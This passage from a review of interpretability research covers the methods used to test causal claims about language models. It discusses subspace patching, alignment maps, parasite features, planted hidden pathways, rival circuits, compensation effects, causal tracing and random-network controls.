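| First B, patched | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 0, 0.5 | A |
| Second B, patched | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25, 0, 0 | A |

Both patches change the answer to "A", but the first does so through u3, which is 0 in every natural state. Its effect is therefore not evidence of how the network normally recognises A.

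In an extended version with a third answer, C, the first patched state gives A in some contexts and C in others, including some where no natural state would give C. A researcher who tested only contexts where it gives A would miss this, and nobody can test every context.

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a penalty when they train the rotation in DAS. The penalty pulls each altered state towards the average of natural states in which the algorithm's variables have the intended values. On a language model with seven billion weights, a small penalty brought the altered states closer to the natural ones without reducing interchange intervention accuracy. On an artificial ten-class task, training with a version of the penalty alone cut the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007. Rotations with less divergence also worked better on classes they had not been trained on.

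The penalty reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence, and Grant and colleagues had no general way to tell them apart. A smaller divergence can also still activate a hidden pathway.

### Planting hidden pathways

Liu and Chen looked for such a test by adding hidden pathways to four language models. The models had to choose "he" or "she" to match a noun such as "king", or "is" or "are" to match a singular or plural subject. The pathways are inactive on every prompt in the benchmark, so they do not change the models' normal answers, but some interventions activate them. Switching the pathways off shows which successful interventions depended on them.

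On the pronoun task, an intervention's distance from the network's natural states was a poor indicator of whether it worked through a planted pathway. Liu and Chen compared successful interventions that used such a pathway with successful ones that did not. Two common distance measures gave the planted-pathway interventions the higher score only 21 to 46 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. A likely reason is that a small change can alter the decision through a planted pathway, while a genuine success often needs a larger one.

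They also trained DAS on the altered models. These are the shares of its successes that got most of their effect from planted pathways, for pathways that push individual units outside their natural range:

| Model | Pronouns | Subject and verb |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

So high interchange intervention accuracy can provide almost no evidence of the natural mechanism if an easier route exists. Liu and Chen added these routes themselves, so the figures do not show how often such routes exist in ordinary models. On GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in later layers cut the share on the pronoun task from nearly 100 per cent to under 5, while the success rate fell only from 94–98 to 87–89 per cent.

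Their own test limits each later unit to the range of values it takes in natural runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the decision disappears. It is good at finding pathways that push single units out of range. When every unit stays in range and only the combination is unnatural, it is much less reliable, and on one task with Qwen2.5-7B none of their tests reliably beat chance.

The test flagged at most 0.8 per cent of successful standard interventions on the unaltered models. Liu and Chen then stopped DAS from using either the direction it had first found or the layer's main direction of variation. DAS still succeeded 2,232 times in Pythia-6.9B, and the test flagged none of these successes. This supports Wu and colleagues, because the genuine signal may extend over more directions than the researcher removed. But in Qwen2.5-7B, the test flagged 49 of 154 such successes on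 the subject-verb task. Nobody knows whether these 49 are illusions, since the models contained no planted pathways to check against.

These low rates are reassuring only about pathways the test can detect. In the altered models, the same threshold detected 80 to 94 per cent of the successes that depended on out-of-range units, but at most 2.6 per cent of those that depended on unnatural combinations of in-range units.

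### Naming the interventions a claim covers

Researchers could settle some of these disputes by saying which interventions a claim covers, including where the replacement values come from, what stays fixed and whether unnatural states count. In the three-unit network, "h2 affects the output" is true if the claim covers every value someone could write into h2, and false if it covers only the values inputs produce. Two people who disagree about h2 may agree about everything the network does. So may two people who use different ablations, one reporting that a circuit keeps 50 per cent of a score and the other 75 per cent.

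The right class of interventions depends on the purpose. Liu and Chen accept that unnatural computation may not matter if the claim is only that a direction is enough to control behaviour.

Even if researchers stated which class of interventions they meant, they would still need tests that can detect hidden pathways to learn how often those pathways affect real experiments. They would also still need to show that an edit to some activations is an intervention on honesty.

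## What counts as a causal variable inside a network

Editing activations intervenes on honesty only if those activations hold a variable we could reasonably call honesty. Researchers usually search for such variables with an alignment map, which re-expresses the activations in new coordinates. They accept a coordinate as the variable if swapping its value between runs changes the output as their hypothesized algorithm predicts. The strength of this evidence depends on which maps they allow, because with a wide enough choice the search can succeed whatever the network computes internally.

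### A map for every algorithm

Sutter and colleagues proved this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Take a network that solves some task, and any algorithm that solves the same task. Under five assumptions, at least one invertible map makes the algorithm a perfect abstraction of the network, provided that every value a researcher swaps in comes from a run on a real input. The assumptions are:

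- One could write the possible inputs in a list, even if the list never ended. This is true of texts and digital images, but not of inputs that can be any real number.
- Different inputs produce different states in every layer, so no layer loses information. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the networks behind most language models, almost certainly have this property before training, if their numbers have unlimited precision.
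- In every layer, each possible answer has at least one state that makes the network clearly prefer it. Language models can fail this condition in theory, but seem to meet it in practice.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a unit of its own, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

An invented example shows how the proof works. A network receives two digits, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1, and outputs "yes" if they differ and "no" otherwise. It has already computed the answer by the layer under study. The layer's state is (h1, h2), where h1 is 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", and h2 is a number that uniquely identifies the input, which the rest of the network does not use. A researcher proposes an algorithm that has not yet computed the answer at this point. It stores x1 in a variable b, then compares b with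 x2.

| Input (x1, x2) | Answer | Network's state (h1, h2) | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | No | (−1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | Yes | (1, 2) | (2, 2) |
| (1, 0) | Yes | (1, 3) | (3, 3) |
| (1, 1) | No | (−1, 4) | (4, 4) |

The researcher assigns the first new coordinate to b and leaves the second unassigned. Each coordinate identifies the whole input, so the first determines x1 and the second determines x2.

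The researcher copies the first coordinate from the run on (1, 1) into the run on (0, 1). The result is (4, 2), which no input produces, so the researcher can choose which state of the network it stands for. The algorithm now has b = 1 and x2 = 1, and answers "no". The researcher therefore lets (4, 2) stand for the state (−1, 42), and the network also answers "no". There are twelve such mixtures, and each can stand for a state with the required answer and an unused serial number. Every swap then has the effect that the algorithm predicts, because the researcher's table encodes the comparison, even though the rest of the network never compares anything.

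The general proof works through the network layer by layer in the same way. If the inputs can be listed, so can all the mixtures that swaps can produce. But if a state clearly favours one answer, so do all the states close to it. Even a tiny region contains more points than any list, so the researcher never runs out of unused states with the required answer.

The fifth assumption matters because a swap between an input and itself changes nothing, whichever invertible map a researcher uses. If the network gets that input wrong, no map can correct the error.

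### Finding the map in practice

The proof shows that a map exists, but researchers have to find it from a limited number of examples. To see how hard this is, Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation in distributed alignment search (DAS) with a reversible neural network, whose input can be computed from its output. They could make this map more powerful by adding layers or units.

They began with the task of judging whether two pairs of objects are alike. With rotations, they reproduced the earlier finding that the two comparisons were easy to find in the network's first layer but not in its third. With the non-linear maps, the score was close to perfect in every layer. Someone who used only rotations might therefore conclude that the network had merged the two comparisons by the third layer, though the results from the non-linear maps give no reason to think so.

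The most powerful maps also reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of over 80 per cent on an untrained network with random weights. But the hypothesized algorithm that only stores the first object stayed near 50 per cent, which is chance, with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the size of their maps, since further tests suggested that the network's state did contain the first object. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this task, because the objects are lists of real numbers, but the result illustrates how training could fail to find a suitable map even if one exists.

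They then tested Pythia, a family of language models available in several sizes and at many stages of training. The models had to complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben went home, and Ben gave the keys to". The hypothesised algorithm has one variable, which records whether the first or the second name is repeated, and it answers with the other name. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million weights learned the task. But with a non-linear map, IIA was perfect on untrained models of every size. It was lower on the fully trained models with 31 million and 70 million weights, perhaps because training had confined their states to a narrow range of directions, making the information harder for the map to extract.

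These untrained models do not meet the theorem's fifth assumption. No map can correct a wrong answer when an input is swapped with itself. The perfect scores must therefore come from swaps between different inputs, where the map can supply the answer.

For the largest model, which began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps, Sutter and colleagues compared maps of different power:

| Map | IIA over the course of training |
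|---|---|
| Non-linear, eight layers | Near-perfect throughout, even before training |
| Non-linear, four layers | The same, apart from a dip around step 1,000 |
| Non-linear, one or two layers | Perfect only later in training |
| Linear | Near-perfect only at the end, rising roughly with the model's own accuracy |

The linear map seems the most trustworthy because its score rises when the model learns the task. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it too may have learned part of the task.

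The paper compares the map in its proof to extreme overfitting, since building it requires complete knowledge of the network and of the algorithm's answer to every mixture. The trained maps, by contrast, worked on examples they had not seen, but they failed on sentences with new names.

### The same dispute about probes

Researchers had already argued about how powerful a probe should be. A simple probe may miss information that the network stores in a complicated form, but a powerful one may learn to compute the answer itself, in which case its success is evidence about the probe rather than the network.

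Some researchers measured how well the same probe could memorise arbitrary labels and discounted its score to match. Others reported the probe's accuracy alongside its complexity, or measured how short a description of the labels could be with the probe's help. According to Sutter and colleagues, none of these proposals settled the dispute.

Interventions test whether a network uses the information that a probe detects. But a powerful alignment map can compute the answer the algorithm requires and then set the network to a state that produces it. The success of an intervention may therefore depend on computation done by the map, just as a probe's accuracy may depend on computation done by the probe.

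### Whether everything computes everything

The theorem resembles the triviality arguments of Putnam and Searle, who argued that if matching a program's steps were enough to run it, almost any object would run almost any program. Suppose a traffic light's program goes from red to green to amber and back to red, and a stone warming in the sun passes through four temperatures. If we label these temperatures red, green, amber and red, the stone has gone through the program's steps.

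One response is that a program also determines what would happen in circumstances that do not arise. If pressing a button would turn the traffic light red early, something in the stone must correspond to the button, and changing it must have the matching effect. Chalmers goes further and requires separate parts whose causal relations match those in the program. Geiger, Harding and Icard note that many people presumed such causal requirements would defeat the triviality arguments.

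The two-digit network shows that the requirements are not enough if the choice of map is free. The variable b has its own coordinate, and copying that coordinate from any input into any other has exactly the effect that the algorithm predicts. The network satisfies the requirements because a researcher can define its "parts" in any way that works.

The theorem's conclusion is still narrower than Putnam's and Searle's. It implies that a large enough network that already gives the right answers carries out every algorithm for reaching them, so the claim that it uses a particular one has no content. It does not imply that a stone can add. The experiments on untrained models come closer to the older argument, because those models did not give the right answers.

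Geiger, Harding and Icard leave open which maps to allow, but worry that a simple intervention on the algorithm may correspond to an unnatural or complex operation on the system. A defender of contrived maps could reply that the algorithm still correctly describes what would happen under each matching intervention. This reply has some force, since a researcher with the table can set b to 1 and get the answer that the algorithm gives. But someone first had to work out that answer for every mixture and find a state that produces it, and the same procedure would have worked for any other set of answers. The researcher's control over the output is therefore evidence only that the network can produce both "yes" and "no".

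Accepting contrived maps would also make claims about representation very easy to make. In the example, a researcher could say that the first coordinate represents x1, x2 or any other fact about the input by choosing an algorithm that stores that fact. Geiger, Harding and Icard warn that looser standards for maps may admit too many of them.

### A neuron that does nothing

In a later paper, *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues show that even a linear map can produce a variable that the network does not use. Allowing only linear maps, such as rotations, prevents the map from holding a table of exceptions but does not rule out such variables.

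They imagine adding one neuron to a language model that knows English grammar. The neuron is −1 if the subject of the sentence is masculine and 1 if it is feminine. It has no outgoing connections, so the enlarged model behaves exactly like the original. Let g be the neuron's value and n the state's position along a direction that controls the next verb, where negative values produce "is" and positive values produce "are". In a simple version with invented numbers, "the man" produces the state (g, n) = (−1, −1) and "the woman" produces (1, −1).

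Suppose a researcher proposes the absurd algorithm that masculine subjects take "is" and feminine ones take "are". The researcher uses an invertible linear map to re-express the state, gender g and number n, as g and n − g. For "the man", these coordinates are −1 and 0. Copying the first coordinate from "the woman" changes them to 1 and 0. This changes n, the sum of the two coordinates, from −1 to 1, so the model continues with "are". Gender seems to control the verb, although nothing in the model depends on g.

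Sutter and colleagues call such a variable a parasite feature. It joins two directions:

- A discriminative direction separates two classes of input, such as masculine and feminine subjects.
- A steering direction changes the output in a predictable way when someone moves the state along it.

In the subspace patching illusion, the patch activates a unit that is dormant on every input, but a parasite feature can use a steering direction that is active on ordinary inputs. In the example, the patched state is (1, 1), which "the women" would also produce, so checking for unnatural states would reveal nothing wrong.

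### When a linear map can make the connection

Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can join the two directions if they are not parallel and the classes are far enough apart. Let k be how far the swap moves the state along the steering direction for each unit of difference along the discriminative direction. In the example k is 1, since raising g by 2 raised n by 2. A suitable k has to do two things:

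- A swap between classes must change the answer wherever the state started. If the classes lie at least 2d apart, no natural state is further than m from zero along the steering direction, and the answer is certain only beyond a threshold t, then k must be greater than (m + t)/2d.
- A swap within a class must leave the answer alone. If members of a class differ by at most s along the discriminative direction, and every natural state is at least c away from the steering threshold, then k must be less than c/s.

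A suitable k exists if (m + t)/2d is less than c/s. For example, with d = 0.9, m = 1, t = 0.2, c = 0.8 and s = 0.1, any k between 0.67 and 8 works. Tight, well-separated classes therefore make parasites easier to build, and researchers also hope to see such classes when looking for a real feature.

With a rotation, the researcher can't choose k so freely, because rotations cannot stretch distances. If the researcher in the example used a rotation and swapped the coordinate halfway between g and n, n would rise by only 1, to 0, the border between "is" and "are". If g were −3 and 3 instead of −1 and 1, n would rise to 2 and the trick would work. Sutter and colleagues prove a second theorem for rotations, with stricter conditions, the most important being that d must exceed m + t.

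The proofs count a swap within a class as correct if the answer stays the same. This is right only if the network gives the algorithm's answer without intervention. In the gender example it doesn't, because the model continues "the woman" with "is" and the algorithm gives "are". Checking the algorithm on unaltered sentences would be enough to reject it. A parasite is much harder to detect when the algorithm gives the right answers and misdescribes only how the network reaches them.

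### Gender, verbs and carrying the one

Sutter and colleagues tested both kinds of case in real models. They rotated the whole state, applied a linear map to two of the rotated coordinates, and then swapped one of the two. Because the linear map can stretch distances, the combined map is slightly more general than the pure rotations that researchers normally use with DAS.

The first case tested an absurd agreement rule, under which feminine subjects take plural verbs, in the language model Pythia-1B. Every subject was singular, so the model normally preferred a singular verb. In many layers, the learned maps strongly shifted the model toward plural verbs for feminine subjects in held-out sentences. Pure rotations had a weaker and less consistent effect.

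The extra stretching did not always matter. Sutter and colleagues repeated the test on two other models and measured the effect on a logarithmic scale, where 2.5 means that the swap multiplies the odds of the target verb over the other verb by about 12. In the best layer of Qwen2-1.5B, the richer maps scored 2.83 and rotations 2.03. In GPT-2 Medium, the richer maps scored 2.46 and rotations 2.53. Rotations may therefore find parasites in some models too, though Sutter and colleagues leave this open.

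The second case is a variable that a researcher might seriously propose. To add 27 and 64, people add 7 and 4, write down 1 and carry 1 to the tens. A published benchmark suggests that language models might have a variable for whether to carry. If so, copying its value from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, should change the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, gets over 99 per cent of such sums right. Rotations had nevertheless failed to find the variable in it, but the slightly richer maps succeeded.

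Sutter and colleagues give three reasons to think that they had found a parasite:

- They removed the two-dimensional part of the state that the map had found, and the model still got 98.8 per cent of its sums right, compared with 99.1 per cent normally. Removing random two-dimensional parts left it at 99.12 per cent, give or take 0.13.
- They trained the same kind of map to make the carry change the answer by 1, 2 or any other number up to 9, instead of by 10. It succeeded at least 96.6 per cent of the time for every number, although no sensible way of adding would use such a variable.
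- The inputs differed along one direction and the answers changed along another, roughly at right angles to it.

The test with other numbers is the most persuasive. If the maps succeed just as well with a carry worth 3, their success with a carry worth 10 is very weak evidence that the model carries tens. The test does not rule out such a variable, though, and Sutter and colleagues accept that the model may store one in a form that linear maps cannot find.

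In another experiment, they gave Llama sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" and asked whether the sentiment was positive or negative. The answer should depend on the adjectives, but they trained a map through which the topic would control it instead, with entertainment counting as positive and food as negative. On words not seen in training, swapping the topic multiplied the ratio of the target answer's probability to the other's by 37. Swaps within a topic also shifted the answer, though less, so the imitation was imperfect.

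Nobody knows how common parasites are among the variables researchers have reported. Sutter and colleagues suspect the conditions for them are widespread, and speculate that probes and sparse autoencoders could also join unrelated directions in this way.

### Restricting the maps

Linearity is the most common restriction. It rules out the lookup table, and there is some evidence that language models store information linearly. As of 2025, Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable that a large pretrained language model stores non-linearly.

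Sutter and colleagues (2025) read the evidence differently, citing findings that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. A circle lies in a plane, though, and a rotation can separate that plane from the rest of the state, so it is less of a problem than it looks. Whether a representation appears linear may also depend on which variable a researcher looks for. A network trained on the board game Othello seemed to store the positions of black and white pieces non-linearly, but Neel Nanda and colleagues found a linear representation when they looked for whether each piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

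Researchers also can't use linear maps to test whether networks store variables linearly. If a rotation fails to find the carry, the model may lack the variable or store it in another form. Researchers could use richer maps to distinguish the two possibilities, but they would again risk inventing the variable.

Another option is to penalise complicated maps, as some researchers did with probes. As the 410-million-weight Pythia model learned the task, simpler and simpler maps were enough to match it to the algorithm, which suggests that the simplest successful map is more informative about the model than the best score. But there is no agreed way to weigh complexity against accuracy. A penalty would also not exclude the carry-one parasite, because its map needed only three more numbers than a rotation of a space with thousands of dimensions.

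Researchers can instead accept a richer map, then test whether the network needs the resulting variable by removing it. The result can mislead because language models sometimes compensate for missing parts. The 98.8 per cent in the carry-one test was also slightly below the range for random removals, so those two dimensions may contribute a little. The check is useless for the agreement rule because the model does not follow that rule.

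The geometry check tests whether the direction that separates the inputs also changes the answer. Sutter and colleagues moved states to many points in the two-dimensional space that each map had found and recorded how the output changed. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, singular subjects lay in the region that produces singular verbs and plural subjects in the region that produces plural ones. For the two parasites, both classes lay in a region where the output did not change, between the regions where it did.

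This test is sensible, but it is calibrated on only one genuine feature. Right angles also suggest, but don't prove, that two directions are unrelated. Sutter and colleagues have no general definition of when two directions "operate independently" in a network. They rely partly on what the variables mean, since a competent model does not need gender to determine a verb's number. That argument doesn't work for the carry, because the carry is supposed to affect the tens digit.

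Work by Zaghw and colleagues on blocks of coordinates suggests that non-linearity itself is not the problem, because even a complicated invertible change within a concept's block leaves the concept intact. For example, if a block stores the cube of a number instead of the number, setting the block still sets the number. A penalty on complexity could therefore reject a map for harmless complexity.

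Mixing coordinates from different blocks can destroy a concept's meaning, but it does not always do so. Suppose x1 and x2 form one block, x3 and x4 form another, and each coordinate is 0 or 1. The first concept is whether x1 and x2 differ, and the second is whether x3 and x4 differ. Flipping both x1 and x2 whenever x3 is 1 mixes the blocks, but it does not change whether either pair differs, so both concepts survive. If the first concept were instead the value of x1, the same mixing would ruin the abstraction.

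Zaghw and colleagues also moved interventions between models. They trained small autoencoders separately on artificial data, fitted maps between corresponding blocks, and found that edits translated from one autoencoder to another had approximately the intended effects. This supports treating a whole block as the causal variable, rather than any single coordinate within it. But their theorem assumes a valid abstraction, so it cannot show whether a block holds a variable the network uses or a parasite.

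## Whether the evidence singles out one explanation

Limiting alignment maps can rule out many contrived matches, but several explanations may still pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for competing explanations in networks small enough for a computer to list the possible explanations and check each one. They matched an algorithm's variables only to whole neurons or groups of neurons, without rotations.

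Their main example is a network that computes XOR, so it outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. In one search, they started from circuits, running every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and keeping those that always gave the right answer. They then tried to label each neuron in these circuits with a logic gate that fitted its activations, such as "both" or "neither". In the other search, they started from an algorithm, looked for neurons that could correspond to its intermediate steps, and kept the candidates with an interchange intervention accuracy of 1.

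The first search found 85 circuits with an average of 536 sets of labels each, or about 45,500 explanations in all. The second search tested two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each. In another network of the same shape, four of the 56 XOR formulas up to a certain depth had perfect matches.

The count of 45,500 probably overstates the disagreement. For one circuit, Méloux and colleagues list 24 sets of labels. In two of these, a neuron receives "not both" and "neither" from the layer before. Under one set, it computes whether at least one of them is true, and under the other, it copies "not both". The two sets differ only when "neither" is true and "not both" is false, which no input can produce. Comparing only what each neuron computes on real inputs reduces the 24 sets to six. Swapping values between two runs might produce the missing combination and decide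 between some of the other sets. But the algorithm-first search used such swaps, and more than one algorithm still passed.

The number of competing explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. With two neurons in each hidden layer, the circuit search found a median of 38 explanations and the algorithm search found a median of 8. With five neurons in each layer, the medians were 910,000 and 3,700. These figures exclude networks for which a search found nothing. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one labelled circuit.

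Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. A network trained on more tasks may have fewer competing explanations, so the counts might not keep growing in a language model. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network, with two layers of 128 neurons, to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers, which were as small as those in the XOR network, contained 3,209 circuits that worked. Each of these can be combined with all of the earlier layers to form a working circuit for the whole network, so the whole network has at least as many.

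### Sufficient parts and necessary parts

A circuit that gives the right answer by itself is sufficient for the behaviour. It is necessary only if the behaviour fails without it. A network with two paths shows why a part can be sufficient without being necessary:

- a = x
- b = x
- y = min(1, a + b)

When x is 1, both paths carry a 1, but the output can't rise above 1.

| Intervention when x = 1 | a | b | Output y |
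|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove a | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove b | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Either path is sufficient on its own, so neither is necessary. A researcher who removed one component at a time would find no effect and might conclude that neither path matters. If the output were max(0, a + b − 1) instead, it would be 1 only when both paths carried a 1, so each path would be necessary but not sufficient.

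Philosophers call the first case overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and both hit it at once. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown. A theory that defines a cause as something without which the effect would not have happened therefore implies that neither throw broke the bottle. Interpretability researchers rely on the same definition whenever they ablate a single component and look for a change.

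Researchers could in principle test every combination of components, but the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small form about 2 × 10^43 combinations. Mueller recommends also injecting a signal where it is normally absent. In the two-path network, setting either a or b to 1 when x is 0 raises the output from 0 to 1, which makes both paths easy to find.

Single ablations can also miss the earlier steps of a mechanism. Mueller re-examined a published circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M, a small language model. One feature in the circuit promoted the next number, but the circuit did not show what produced it, because the method had kept only components with a measurable effect on the final output. Mueller searched instead for components that affected the feature. These included features for particular numbers, then for sequences of numbers, then for increasing sequences.

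Mueller concedes that no one had yet found true overdetermination in large language models. More often, components' effects add together, so removing any one of them changes the output. If the output of the two-path network were a + b, removing a would lower it from 2 to 1. However, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites some later evidence of redundancy, from a study of Llama-2 7B that found interchangeable pathways writing the answer at the same time.

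### Components that compensate

In a related case, a backup becomes active only when the main component fails. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Similarly, an ablation reveals the main component's role, but a researcher will find the backup's role only after removing the main component.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this kind of compensation in a language model with seven billion weights. They gave it 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a person plays, and replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts. They then compared the layer's direct effect, which is what it contributes to the score of the model's preferred answer with everything else held fixed, with the total effect, which is how much the score changes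 when the later layers respond to the replacement.

In most layers, the total effect of ablation was smaller than the layer's direct contribution to the score, even though damage to one layer could disrupt those that depend on it. After the ablation, a later attention layer often contributed more than usual, and some late layers that normally lower the score of the preferred answer lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70 per cent of the loss, so ablating a layer that contributed 10 points would lower the score by only about 3.

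McGrath and colleagues describe complete compensation with the equation y = x + f(x, u). Normally, the component x equals the input u, and f is 0. If x takes any other value, f equals u. Setting x to 0 therefore leaves y equal to u, even though x produced the whole output in the normal run.

A small total effect is thus weak evidence that a component did little. It shows what would happen without the component, but explaining what produced this particular answer requires the direct effect as well. Earlier researchers had suspected that compensation came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. The model in this study was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training may sometimes break components, which would make spare capacity useful.

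### Rival circuits in language models

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for rival circuits in GPT-2. They used the same kind of name-completion task as Sutter and colleagues, with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They trained a program to select connections that could perform the task with all other connections set to zero, then ran it again with a penalty for choosing the same connections.

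The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each about 4 per cent of the network's total, and shared only 96. Both chose the right name every time. Another search produced a circuit of just three connections, but the program could still find good circuits after excluding any one of the three.

Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for the same task coexist in normal operation, unlike backups that take over after damage. Their results are strong evidence that a sparse, accurate circuit need not be unique, but weaker evidence that the mechanisms coexist in normal operation. Removing the first circuit left 1,193 of the second circuit's connections in place, but the remaining network chose the right name only 46 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. Either the 96 shared connections matter to both circuits, or other parts of the network interfere when the first circuit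 is missing. The program also trained each circuit to succeed in isolation, so a circuit might do the task in a way that the full network never does.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested how many neurons in a group were needed. One question required a model to get from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then from Simba to Scar. Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from a run on the simpler question of who the main character is. The model then answered "Simba" instead of "Scar". Replacing the values of 12 random neurons in the same way never changed the answer to any of the questions.

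Twelve neurons form only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all. On the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough to change the preferred answer in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B. On many questions, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it:

| Model | Questions where the full group changed the preferred answer | Of these, questions where two separate subsets each did so |
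|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 | 7 |

Separate subsets were much more common when the model only slightly favored the right answer. This makes sense if the neurons' effects roughly add up, as Yavuz found, because a few neurons can then reverse a slight preference. Researchers may therefore find several subsets partly because they count only whether the answer changes. If they reported the size of each neuron's effect, they might not need to choose between the subsets.

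The circuit researchers find also depends on whether they build it from large components or single neurons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) studied five language models and found that circuits made of large components were similar across examples of a task, but also across unrelated tasks. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to a task but varied between examples.

### Where a model stores a fact

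Researchers often support a claim about where a model stores a fact by editing the model there. For example, they may infer that certain weights stored the Eiffel Tower's location because editing those weights makes the model place the tower in Rome. Two studies, from 2023 and 2025, made this inference look much weaker.

In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues proposed causal tracing, a way to find where a model carries a fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.92. Adding random noise to the words "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. A researcher then restores the original activations at one place in the network and measures how far the probability recovers:

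Tracing effect = P(Seattle | noise, activations restored) − P(Seattle | noise)

Meng and colleagues found the largest average effects in early and middle MLP blocks, which process each position in the text separately. They then designed ROME, an editing method that changes the weights of one such block. ROME was very good at replacing facts, which seemed to confirm that the blocks stored them.

Hase and colleagues tested whether edits to individual facts work better at layers with a larger tracing effect, as they should if tracing finds where a fact is stored. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, and edited each fact at several layers. At the layer that ROME normally edits, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and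 adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

ROME's average success was above 96 per cent in every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But tracing also predicted little when they used other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact. It helped most when they changed the editing task to use the same noisy input as tracing, but it still explained only about 3 per cent more of the variation.

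These results refute the assumption that causal tracing shows which layer to edit. The traced activations could still carry the fact, because an edit elsewhere could override it. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that some happen to. They conclude that tracing and editing address different questions.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested the inference from editing to localisation more directly. An earlier method had used probes to select 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B, then added a fixed vector to each head's output to make the model more truthful. Wang and Veitch repeated this and found that editing the selected heads worked much better than editing random ones, which seemed to strongly support localisation.

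But the fixed vector was a crude edit. The researchers then trained the best edit they could find for the 16 selected heads, and it worked about as well as retraining the attention layers throughout the model. Edits trained for 16 random heads were often just as good. When they tried 24 heads one at a time, editing any one of five was enough, although none of those five had scored well on the probes.

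Even a near-perfect edit at a single head therefore provides little evidence that the head encodes truthfulness. A defender of localisation could object that a trained edit may add a new behaviour to the model, while the crude edit depends more on information already in the head. Wang and Veitch reply that the crude edit had a built-in bias because it used statistics from the same activations as the probes used to choose the heads. Their results leave open whether the selected heads carry special information about truth. Editing these heads worked slightly better than editing random ones for changing the probabilities of fixed multiple-choice answers, but Wang and Veitch do not consider this rigorous evidence.

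### Choosing the right control

A control can show whether a test would have succeeded even if the proposed explanation were false. One such control applies the same method to a network with random weights, as Geiger and colleagues did for alignment search.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) applies this control to sparse autoencoder features. Usually, a language model writes a description of each feature, and the score measures how well the description predicts when the feature is active. As the title indicates, these scores can be as high for a random network as for a trained one. A random network's activations still depend on the text, so a description may predict them without revealing anything the network has learned to do.

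*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), also by Méloux and colleagues, is named after a brain-scanning study that found apparent activity in a dead salmon. When researchers test thousands of measurements without correcting for the number of tests, some will look significant by chance. Joshi and colleagues cite both papers as warnings that structure can score well on a well-designed measure and still be no better than a random baseline.

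Random neurons in a trained network are a weaker control. In another experiment, Yavuz asked Qwen3-0.6B for the capitals of countries and chose 12 neurons whose removal reduced its preference for the right answer by 27 per cent. Removing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from a question about a different country also had almost no effect, because the activations were nearly the same on every question. The neurons affected the answer, but there was no sign that they held information about the particular country. Showing that neurons hold specific information therefore requires a control that changes only that information.

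Controls can rule out bad explanations, but two competing explanations may both do far better than a random baseline. In the XOR networks, for instance, every surviving explanation already had a perfect score.

### Guarantees for a score

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, addresses a different weakness, which is that researchers usually report an average over a limited sample of interventions. The method first requires them to state which inputs and interventions the average covers. If each test gives a score from 0 to 1, then after n tests the true average lies within

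√( log(2/δ) / 2n )

of the observed one, with probability at least 1 − δ. For a margin of 0.05 and 95 per cent confidence, this takes 738 tests.

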